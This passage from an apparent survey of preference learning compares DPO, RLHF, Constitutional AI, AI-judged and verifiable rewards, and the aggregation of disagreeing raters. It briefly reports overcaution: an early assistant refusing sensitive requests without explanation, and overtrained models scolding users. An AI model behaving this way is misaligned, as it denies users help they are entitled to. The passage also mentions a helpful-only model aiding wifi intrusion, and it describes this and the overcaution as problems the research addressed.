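The worked case therefore shows a limit that both methods share. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive the same result for any pair. If a fraction α of raters prefer the first response, the best policy under either method satisfies

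$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A smaller β gives the raters' preferences more weight. At β = 0.25, the log gap in the worked case becomes +1, so the policy favours the response that raters prefer. But a smaller β also lets the policy move further from the reference model everywhere else.

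How often this limit matters is less clear. Yang's team estimated that it affects 45.5% of pairs for their Llama 3 model with β at 0.1. But the rewards they used would change the log gap by only 0.20 on average, which implies a typical reward gap of 0.02. If those rewards were on the Bradley–Terry scale, raters would prefer the better response only 50.5% of the time. They were probably on some other scale, which would make the estimate far too high. Chen and colleagues used the actual proportions of raters who preferred each response in another dataset, and calculated that an ideally trained Zephyr model would rank at least 90% of pairs correctly at every value of β they tried.

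The real Zephyr and Tülu 2, both trained with DPO, gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 42% of pairs. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, trained with RLHF, did so in 40%. Long responses have low probabilities because they contain more tokens, and raters often choose the longer response. Adjusting for length raised all three scores to 53% or 54%, only slightly better than chance.

Part of the explanation is that DPO can almost finish learning from a comparison without reversing the reference model's ranking. The log gaps in Yang's data had a standard deviation of 47. Suppose a pair starts at −47, β is 0.1 and the dataset records a single win for the chosen response. When the log gap reaches −1, the rejected response is still more likely, but the loss has fallen to 0.01 and the comparison has lost about 98% of its initial influence on the policy.

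A policy that ranks a pair of responses wrongly can still be a good assistant, because people read what it generates, and it may rarely generate either response in the pair. Chen's group found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training but moved in opposite directions once the policy was far from the reference model.

Yang's paper proposes a remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which trains the policy to prefer the chosen response by an extra margin. The margin is larger when the reference model gives the two responses low probabilities. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, CPO had a win rate of 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO. The difference was much larger when the researchers deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. In that case, CPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24% to 28%, compared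 with 15% to 17% for DPO.

These results are good evidence that DPO depends on a decent reference model, but not that RLHF would have done better with a poor one, since the experiments didn't include RLHF. CPO improves on DPO by targeting a better policy than the one RLHF would produce.

SimPO, another method in the comparison, avoids the problem by dropping the reference model and scoring a response by its average log probability per token. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 30.0%, slightly higher than DPO's, but unlike DPO's, its objective is not derived from maximizing a reward with a KL penalty.

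### Does DPO need the Bradley–Terry model?

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates three parts of DPO: a penalty for diverging from the reference model, a theory of how people choose, and a loss function. These fit together so neatly in the original derivation that DPO's success can seem to support its theory of choice, the Bradley–Terry model.

Their framework draws on a 1974 theory of choice by Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne. Its central condition is that if people prefer A to B at least as strongly as D to E, and B to C at least as strongly as E to F, then they must prefer A to C at least as strongly as D to F. People may also decline to choose between options that are too different to compare. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow this, because the probabilities it assigns to the two choices always add up to 1.

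The main result is that any valid pair of reward and loss functions is compatible with any choice model in the framework. The framework also includes some non-convex losses and existing variants of DPO that add margins or correct for length. Developers can therefore change the loss without adopting a new theory of how raters choose, and a loss that works well in training is poor evidence for any one of these theories.

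The framework's condition on strength appears to rule out circular preferences when nobody abstains, and the paper's only experiment is a toy one. Compatibility also doesn't guarantee that training with the wrong choice model will recover what raters want.

### Choosing between the methods in practice

Comparisons of DPO and PPO are fairest when both methods are well tuned. The original DPO experiments had trouble with PPO, and Xu's team suspected that poor settings were the cause. They found that PPO worked best with large batches, rewards rescaled within each batch, and a reference model that is slowly updated toward the policy. With these changes, PPO beat DPO in all their tests, from dialogue to programming.

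The reference model changes during training, which lets the policy move further from its starting point than a fixed reference would, so the improvement doesn't come only from optimizing the same objective better. The most striking figure, a rise from 16.4% to 22.4% on competitive programming problems, compares a 34-billion-parameter PPO model with DeepMind's older AlphaCode, not with DPO.

Meta reached the opposite conclusion with Llama 3, finding that DPO performed better than PPO. Both results can be right because Meta's fresh comparisons reduce DPO's coverage problem and PPO's results depend heavily on its settings.

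A separate reward model may also generalise better. A 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, cited by Yang and colleagues, found that DPO's implicit reward was significantly worse than an explicit reward model at judging responses unlike those in its training data. This matters most when a policy will produce many such responses.

DPO's advantage in memory and computation has shrunk. Liu and colleagues list several newer reinforcement learning methods, including GRPO and RLOO, that need less of both than PPO because they omit its critic, the model that predicts reward. Unlike DPO, these methods still have to generate responses throughout training.

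By 2025 and 2026, the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning depended largely on what kind of feedback developers had. DPO can learn only from comparisons, as *Reinforcement Learning* notes, whereas reinforcement learning can use any reward, including an automatic check of whether an answer is correct. DPO suits a developer with a fixed set of good comparisons, a sound reference model and a limited budget. Reinforcement learning makes more sense when a reliable reward can score new responses from the model being trained. Olmo 3 was trained with DPO and then with reinforcement learning using checkable rewards.

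## Comparisons made by AI judges, written principles and checkable rewards, 2022 to 2026

DPO and reinforcement learning both need a training signal, which for the first chat assistants came mostly from human raters. In December 2022, Anthropic replaced part of its human data with choices made by a language model. Three years later, the Allen Institute for AI published the complete training recipe for Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model trained without raters' comparisons at any stage.

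### From a principle to a comparison

Anthropic's earlier harmlessness data had taught its assistant to refuse sensitive requests without explaining why. *Constitutional AI* describes a way to fix this without new human labels. The method starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which will help with almost anything. Asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. The software then prompts it to list what is harmful or illegal about its reply and to rewrite it accordingly. In the new version, the assistant calls the plan an invasion of privacy and advises against it.

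Each prompt goes through four such rounds, each using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Anthropic fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten replies, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each prompt. Another language model, the feedback model, then receives a multiple-choice question containing both replies and a randomly chosen principle. One principle asks which reply a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The feedback model's probabilities for the answers "(A)" and "(B)" become the label, and training then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF.

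A human rater's choice is usually recorded as a win or a loss, whereas the AI judge's label is a fraction q, the probability that A is better. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the best gap between the two scores is log(q/(1−q)), which is 0.85 for a label of 70%. For a label of 100% the best gap is infinite, the same problem that one-sided comparisons cause for DPO. Fractional labels worked much better than labels rounded to a win or a loss.

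Anthropic also let the feedback model reason in writing before it answered. The model then gave nearly all the probability to one option, and the resulting assistant gave more extreme replies. Limiting q to between 40% and 60% worked best, so the target gap for any comparison was at most 0.41. This fix is crude because it treats obvious cases almost like close ones.

### The human labels that remained

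The feedback model supplied 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, but Anthropic still used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Anthropic had also used human comparisons to train the assistant that wrote the critiques and rewrites. People wrote the principles, the worked examples that showed the models what to do, and 42,496 of the provocative prompts.

Human raters also found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for both qualities, and it almost never dodged a question. But these raters were told to prefer a reply that explained its objections over an equally harmless one that avoided the subject. The human comparisons used to train the other assistant predated that instruction, and Anthropic thinks they probably rewarded evasion. The two assistants therefore differed in both the source of their comparisons and the instructions behind them. Human comparisons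 made under the new instructions might have produced an equally good assistant.

The clearer advantage was that researchers could correct the model's behavior faster. Overtrained versions scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the replies seemed to improve. With human labels, the same change would have required new instructions for the labelers and thousands of new comparisons.

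### UltraFeedback

Researchers soon used AI labels to judge general quality as well as harmlessness. *ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes the dataset later used to train Zephyr. Its roughly 64,000 prompts came from six public datasets, and four models picked at random from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. The pool included strong and weak models from the same families, so that a particular writing style would appear in both good and bad answers.

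GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received all four answers together, along with a written description of each score. In a separate step, it wrote a critique of each answer and gave the answer an overall score.

A reward model trained only on these ratings predicted people's choices in four human preference datasets 66.8% of the time on average. Adding human comparisons to the training data raised this to 71.0%. Cui's team also asked three students to judge 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, close to the rate of about 56% between pairs of students. On reasoning questions, the students' verdicts matched an expert's answer key more closely than GPT-4's did.

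DPO needs one winner per pair, so developers reduce the four ratings to a single choice. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference paper, tested what the resulting labels represent by scoring 500 of the pairs with other models. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a scorer trained to judge safety agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly less than chance. The sample is small, but the result isn't surprising, because none of the four ratings measures safety and Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include safety conversations. A developer who trains on the labels gives the four rated qualities priority over safety, perhaps without noticing.

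### The scoring bug

In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the UltraFeedback dataset by overall score and found that some answers with a perfect 10 had scathing critiques. Their bug report, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), explains that answers with scores of 1 or less had ended up with high scores such as 10. A search for top scores paired with hostile critiques found about 1,800 suspect cases. Argilla put the number at about 2,000, or 3% of the prompts.

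In its announcement of Notus, a model released on 1 December 2023, Argilla said it had avoided the faulty overall scores by ranking the answers by the average of their four ratings, which changed the preferred answer in about 50% of cases. This much larger figure measures the effect of changing the ranking method, though it is easy to mistake for the effect of the bug.

The bug can explain only a small part of that change. Most of it arose because GPT-4 had assessed the same answers using two methods, which often ranked different answers first. Two unrelated rankings of four answers would have different top answers 75% of the time, so the two methods agreed more often than they would by chance, but not reliably. Some of the difference may come from ties, since averages of four whole-number ratings are often equal.

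Notus used Zephyr's recipe with the new choices. It scored 91.4% on AlpacaEval, against Zephyr's 90.6%, and 7.30 on MT-Bench, against 7.34. Replacing half the chosen answers made almost no difference to either score. Perhaps the old and new choices were about equally good, and both contrasted well enough with the rejected answers. GPT-4 also judges both benchmarks, so they are poor evidence of which choices people would have endorsed.

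### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, nobody has to compare answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute, introduced a final stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each response.

*Olmo 3* uses three kinds of check. In mathematics, a program puts the model's answer into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs the response against a set of tests. For instructions, it checks explicit constraints. Lambert's *Preference Data* gives the example of a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the first letters but not the quality of the poem.

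The training algorithm is a version of GRPO, the method that does without PPO's critic. The policy writes a group of G responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25. The correct responses get an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25, so training makes the correct ones more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group doesn't change the policy, so the developers discard such groups. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the advantages unchanged, just as it leaves Bradley–Terry preference probabilities unchanged. Even an absolute reward therefore works as a comparison between responses to the same prompt.

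The developers also dropped the KL penalty and found that this didn't cause overoptimisation. That is plausible for maths problems, because strange text that can fool a learned reward model doesn't make a wrong answer pass a correctness check. But a check can measure only part of what the developers want. When they trained a model on instruction constraints alone, it followed constraints better but its general chat score fell. Training on a mixture of tasks prevented the decline.

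Another weakness of code tests is that someone has to write them. For much of Olmo 3's code data, a language model rewrote the problem, solved it and wrote the tests. The developers kept a problem if the model's solution passed more than 80% of the tests, then removed the tests the solution failed. This filters out bad tests, but it could also remove tests that exposed errors in the solution.

### Rubrics for everything else

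Some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no reference answer. One approach is to write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and have a judge model decide which criteria each response meets. For a question about sudden chest pain, a rubric might give two points for advice to call an ambulance, give one for asking about other symptoms, and subtract one for a confident diagnosis. A response that advises calling an ambulance and gives a confident diagnosis, but doesn't ask about other symptoms, would score 1.

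A rubric can be written for a single prompt, whereas Anthropic's 16 principles applied to any conversation. It also divides a vague judgement into several easier ones. But someone still has to decide how much weight each criterion gets, and the policy gets no reward for qualities the rubric leaves out.

UltraFeedback's descriptions of each score are a general-purpose rubric. Olmo 3 uses a looser method for chat, in which a judge model, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, scores each response's quality from 0 to 1, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison. The same Qwen model, with its reasoning mode on, also wrote the chosen responses in Olmo 3 Think's DPO pairs, so the new model can pick up Qwen's tendencies from both the scores and those responses.

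### Recipes that publish their stages

Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 were all trained first with supervised fine-tuning, then on comparisons, and then by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5, an open model from Switzerland, was instead trained with reinforcement learning before DPO, and its training ended with an added alignment stage.

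Post-training still includes a comparison stage, but people rarely make the comparisons. *Olmo 3* describes the earlier Tülu and OLMo pipelines as using AI judges in the style of UltraFeedback. Those pipelines need many different models to produce useful contrasts, and few open reasoning models were available. For Olmo 3 Think, the developers therefore paired answers from a large model and a small one, and labeled the large model's answer as better. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) puts the number of pairs at about 200,000.

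Further fine-tuning on the large model's answers made Olmo 3 worse, but training it with DPO to prefer those answers to poor ones improved it. On ten tests, the 7-billion-parameter Think model averaged 71.9 with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alone, and 74.1 when DPO was added between the two stages. Each figure comes from a single run.

### Buying human comparisons

Cost explains much of the move away from raters. A contract that Lambert calls small costs half a million dollars and typically runs for six weeks, with data arriving in weekly batches. Buyers often throw out much of the early data while they and the supplier work out what data they want. Buyers hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. The comparisons should involve responses from the model in training or a closely related model, so a delay can make the data out of date. Lambert thinks developers have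 probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never contributed to a final model.

A team that can pay for human preference data may still struggle to get it, because suppliers have a limited workforce and favour large budgets and well-known customers. Lambert writes that some suppliers delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Many newer teams avoid these problems by using AI feedback or a ready-made reward model.

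Standard contract terms also help keep the data secret, because they often forbid the buyer to publish it. In his book, Lambert finds no open model that fully shares both such data and how its developers collected it. In *Lecture 8*, he instead says "very few" do, and considers NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets the best examples. The instructions for raters usually stay private too. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions in 2022 but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy.

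Commercial developers disclose much less than the open projects. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a proprietary mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. The card also has a section on crowd workers, so people evidently still do some of the work. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the two models' training data and methods as undisclosed. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

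Companies still pay for human comparisons, partly to test models. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of offering such tests to companies. Lambert thinks the human data still used in training comes mainly from people writing prompts and working on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

### Where a model's manner comes from

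The Allen Institute tested Olmo 3 after every stage, so the results show roughly at which stage different traits appear. The table gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter models. The AlpacaEval win rates are adjusted for length, and AIME is a mathematics competition for school students.

| Model and test | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
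| Instruct, AlpacaEval | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | – |
| Instruct, AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | – |
| Instruct, safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | – |
| Think, AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Think, AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Think, safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

In both models, the comparison stage improved chat quality the most, but reinforcement learning then reversed part of the gain. For the Think model, longer reinforcement learning reversed all of it. Comparison training was therefore still the main way to produce a style that an AI judge rates highly, at least in these two models.

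The case is weaker for values, if the safety score is a good measure of them. Olmo 3's Instruct model scored highest on safety after fine-tuning, and its Think model made most of its safety gain in the longest reinforcement learning run. The earlier study of three small open models likewise found that most of their sycophancy was present before preference training. A model can acquire much of its character by imitating example answers, and Olmo 3's examples came largely from other language models.

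Raters may still have influenced these answers through the comparisons used to train the older models. Nobody can trace those preferences back to particular people or to the instructions they followed. For commercial models, outsiders can't even tell which stage matters most.

### Who chooses the principles

Anthropic argues for a written constitution on the grounds that developers can't avoid choosing principles, and that unwritten ones are harder to examine. Writing them down does improve transparency, because anyone can read 16 principles and object to one of them, while nobody can read tens of thousands of preference judgments and summarise what they add up to.

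Constitutional AI doesn't settle whose preferences should count. Anthropic's researchers wrote its 16 principles themselves, in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way, and so took over the raters' role in defining harmlessness. They thought a wider group should revise the principles and adapt them to the settings where people would use the model.

The people who write the principles don't fully control how the feedback model applies them. People disagree about what a wise and ethical person would say, so the model's judgments depend on patterns in its own training data. Publishing the principles also doesn't show that the finished model follows them. Lambert similarly points out that outsiders can't audit the path from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, to the data and then to the model.

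Principles can also conflict, and drawing them at random averages their judgments without anyone deciding which should take priority. Suppose an AI judge gives reply A a 90% chance of being better under one principle and a 20% chance under another. If training uses each principle equally often on similar pairs, the average label is 55% and the reward model learns a reward gap of only 0.20. The two replies then score almost the same, even though each principle clearly favors a different one. The pooled totals in Bradley's pork test similarly hid the opposite tastes of its two judges.

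## One reward for raters who disagree, 2023 to 2026

RLHF and DPO give each response one score for all raters. Fitting that score averages out occasional mistakes if the raters share a standard, but if they want different things, it determines whose preferences count for more.

Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer response A, valuing it at 1 and response B at 0, while the other 40% strongly prefer B, valuing it at 10 and A at 0. If every rater always picks their favourite, A wins 60% of comparisons and the fitted reward puts A ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Yet the average benefit is 0.6 for A and 4 for B, assuming a unit of benefit means the same for everyone. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the minority would make the same choices if they valued B at 1,000. Training then enlarges the majority's lead. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equally often, the best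 policy gives A 98% of the time.

If raters sometimes choose the option they like less, their choices show a little about how strong their preferences are. Suppose each rater follows a personal Bradley–Terry model with these values. The 60% then choose A only 73% of the time, and the 40% almost never choose it. A wins 44% of comparisons, and the fitted reward is 0.25 higher for B than for A. But choices show the strength of a preference only when it is mild, because raters choose an option worth 10 more about as reliably as one worth 1,000 more.

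### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of evenly sampled pairs, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another.

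Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although most raters prefer A to either alternative. That makes A the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to select the Condorcet winner among the known failures that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. B is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but it's harder to justify the influence of C, which nobody ranks first. Without C in the dataset, A would score higher than B. If A and B appear equally often, B scores higher only when C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. Whoever chooses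 the responses to compare can therefore change which one scores highest, even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO's implicit rewards follow the same order. To test how much the choice of pairs matters, they estimated how much groups of respondents valued each answer to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. Because the comparisons were simulated from real survey answers, these figures are only a rough guide to preference datasets.

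The Borda count ranks responses in the same order as average benefit when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The rankings differ when a minority cares far more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices removes information that a few students badly need. The researchers also acknowledge that a rule giving full weight to strong feelings could let the people with the most extreme views control the result.

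### How RLHF differs from an election

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out that voters in an election usually have a fixed list of candidates, whereas raters see only a few of the unlimited possible responses, and few raters see any particular one. The reward model must also score responses that nobody has seen. Dai and Fleisig argue that researchers have concentrated on generalising to such responses and neglected how to combine conflicting preferences.

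Some standards for judging voting rules can be adapted to reward models. For example, if everyone prefers one response to another by a clear margin, the reward model should score it higher by at least that margin, even if neither response was in the training data. A ban on ties has no obvious equivalent, because a reward model is meant to score responses rather than elect one. Dai and Fleisig's version of the Condorcet standard is closer to a standard of average benefit than to majority rule. It averages how much each person gains, so in the opening example it would favour B, which most raters reject.

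Dai and Fleisig also worry less than Siththaranjan and colleagues about raters who misreport their preferences. Raters can benefit from misreporting under the Borda count. In the table above, those who favour A could make it win by claiming to prefer C to B, which would cut B's count from 70% to 40%. Dai and Fleisig think such tactics matter less when there are very many responses, and cite a study of a simpler task in which about 10% of participants had to coordinate to have much effect. This finding is less reassuring when a small group makes most of the comparisons, as in Anthropic's early data collection.

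### How often raters disagree, and about what

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Raters favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where every preference was slight. The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and noted likely causes, often more than one per pair. The table gives the most common causes that appeared in both datasets.

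| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Level of difficulty | 10% | 10% |

Raters disagreed about two answers to the question of whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. Raters as a group often favour longer answers, but evidently many individuals don't.

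Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect personal taste rather than mistakes. Their evidence is suggestive, since they inferred the causes from the text instead of asking the raters. Some raters may also have had no stable preference between the two responses.

Ordinary reward models did not recognise contested pairs, whose two responses should ideally get closer scores than those in agreed pairs. When a contested pair was compared with an agreed one, the contested pair had the smaller score gap only 40% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. An AI judge did no better, declaring a winner in 74% of MultiPref's contested pairs and 73% of its agreed ones.

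Developers usually can't check for this. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) note in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public preference datasets either had one rater per comparison or merged several raters' answers into one label. They urge developers to publish each rater's answers, as the makers of HelpSteer2 have since done.

### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a distribution of scores. In the simpler version, the network outputs an average μ and a spread s, and predicts

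$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

This is Thurstone's formula with a separate spread for each response. A wide spread suggests that people disagree about that response or judge it by different standards.

The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons, hiding which of the two standards each rater had used. They measured the share of the variation in scores that the text itself explained. It was 89% for a model trained on the helpfulness data and 77% for one trained on the harmlessness data, but only 53% for one trained on both, so the method had detected the mixture of standards.

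Developers can also use the spread to train more cautiously, by scoring each response near the bottom of its distribution. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model trained on both datasets scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. A second version of the distributional model did so 32% of the time when judged by its average scores but 13% when judged by its low ones, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring. The distributional model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. Cautious scoring gives something close to a veto to whoever dislikes a response most, which makes more sense for dangerous requests than for harmless ones, such as requests for poems.

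Zhang and colleagues improved the method by also using ties and the strength of each stated preference. On MultiPref, their model gave a contested pair of responses a higher disagreement score than an uncontested pair 62% of the time, which is better than chance but still weak, with no loss of accuracy in predicting raters' choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone don't always reveal which response has the higher average benefit, so no such model can fully recover how much people care.

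### How much benefit can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much harm this missing information can do. They put each user's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that a user chooses the first of two responses with probability σ(κ(u₁ − u₂)), where u₁ and u₂ are that user's values for the two responses. κ, which is unrelated to the KL weight β, sets how closely choices follow values. A user picks a response with value 1 over one with value 0 in 73% of cases when κ is 1 and 99% when κ is 5.

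A method's distortion is the highest average value any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users could get half the benefit they might have had. When each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

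for every population, even with unlimited users. This is 1.08 when κ is 1, 2.5 when κ is 5 and 5.0 when κ is 10.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons don't reveal the best response. Let κ be 5, and suppose 20% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. A's average value is 0.20, and each other response's is 0.08. But the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one almost balance, so A wins only 50.1% of its comparisons. A slight adjustment to the numbers makes it exactly 50%. Every response then has the same win rate, and a method can only guess which one is worth about 2.5 times as much as the rest.

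RLHF and DPO can do worse than this minimum. Without a KL limit, their distortion is at least about κ when κ is large, which is twice the minimum, and at most the square of the formula above. With a limit, it can grow exponentially with κ. In the example behind this result, nearly all comparisons involve a popular response that the reference model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks two less popular responses in the wrong order. The KL limit prevents the policy from shifting to the popular response, so it picks the worse of the other two, which the reward model ranks higher.

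These are worst cases, and ordinary populations may lose much less. Gölz and colleagues also leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the compared responses come from the reference model itself. Developers already had other reasons to use the model's own responses, and doing so would at least rule out that example.

### A policy that no other policy beats

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do away with the single score. Their preference model takes two responses at once and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Training looks for

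$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

which is a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. For practical use, they add a KL penalty.

One of their examples has three types of rater. Type 1 always picks B over A, type 2 picks A over C, and type 3 picks C over B. Each type chooses at random within the other two pairs. As a group, the raters prefer B to A, A to C, and C to B, although no individual has circular preferences. If type 1 makes up 32% of raters and the others 34% each, a reward model scores A slightly higher than B or C. RLHF with no KL penalty would then always give A, although raters prefer B to A in 66% of comparisons. The Nash policy gives A 34% of the time, B 34%, and C 32%.

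In a test on Reddit summaries, the best Nash version beat an RLHF model about 60% of the time, with Google's PaLM 2 as judge. Munos and colleagues say this result doesn't establish which method is better, because the two methods used different learned models.

The theoretical case for Nash learning is stronger. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, with or without a KL limit and regardless of how developers choose the pairs. But its result still depends only on how often responses win. In the opening example, where everyone chooses firmly, it would give A every time.

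A policy can do better by using information about its users. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a policy that adapts to the groups a user belongs to, and extend the guarantee to every group at once, even when groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The worst case improves only when the chosen groups predict what people want.

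### The comparisons a direct loss must discard

Shirali and colleagues looked for a loss like DPO's that would find the policy with the highest average reward minus the KL penalty. They proved that anonymous comparisons aren't enough for this, so they considered much richer data, in which one rater of every type judges each pair.

In one example, three types of reader are equally common. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values a short summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 0. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the other two at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33 and medium ones 1.00, but DPO ranks medium first because readers prefer it to each alternative 50.3% of the time.

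A loss that uses only unanimous choices avoids this error. If Δ is a type's reward for the first response minus its reward for the second, then

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose the first})}{P(\text{all choose the second})} = \prod_{\text{types}} \frac{\sigma(\Delta)}{\sigma(-\Delta)} = e^{\text{sum of the }\Delta\text{s}}$$

For medium against short, the three gaps are 1, −3 and 1. All three readers agree on medium 2.5% of the time and on short 6.9% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio of medium's rate to short's is −1, which is the sum of the gaps, so the unanimous choices correctly show that short is better on average.

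The drawback is that the loss discards every comparison on which the readers disagree, which is 91% of them. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference model must discard every comparison on which the types disagree if it is to find the best policy reliably.

In an experiment with Llama 3 and three simulated types of rater, training with the unanimous-choice loss produced the correct ranking of responses by average reward 71.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. But the software redrew the simulated choices for each pair until all three types agreed. With people, this would mean asking the same question repeatedly until they agreed.

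A more practical option is to train a reward model for each type of rater, average the scores, relabel the dataset and then use DPO. This uses every comparison but requires developers to know each rater's type. If they know only which comparisons came from the same rater, they can still partly correct DPO's error.

### What the raters are there to do

Average benefit is only one possible goal. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles a rater can have. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. The same split between A and B calls for a different response in each case.

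| Raters' role | What a 60–40 split means | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Some raters misread the designers' standard | Ask the designers, then retrain or replace raters |
| Evidence about a fact | Some raters are wrong | Find better-informed raters or take the majority view |
| Evidence about a community's views | The community is divided | Survey a representative sample and keep the percentages |
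| Authority | Representatives disagree about what to do | Settle the matter by a fair procedure |

OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters for agreement with its researchers, and Coyne classes these raters as extending the designers' judgement. The designers can overrule any rater in that role, and how much the raters benefit on average doesn't matter. Anthropic's 2022 project gave raters much more freedom, and Coyne interprets it as a search for evidence.

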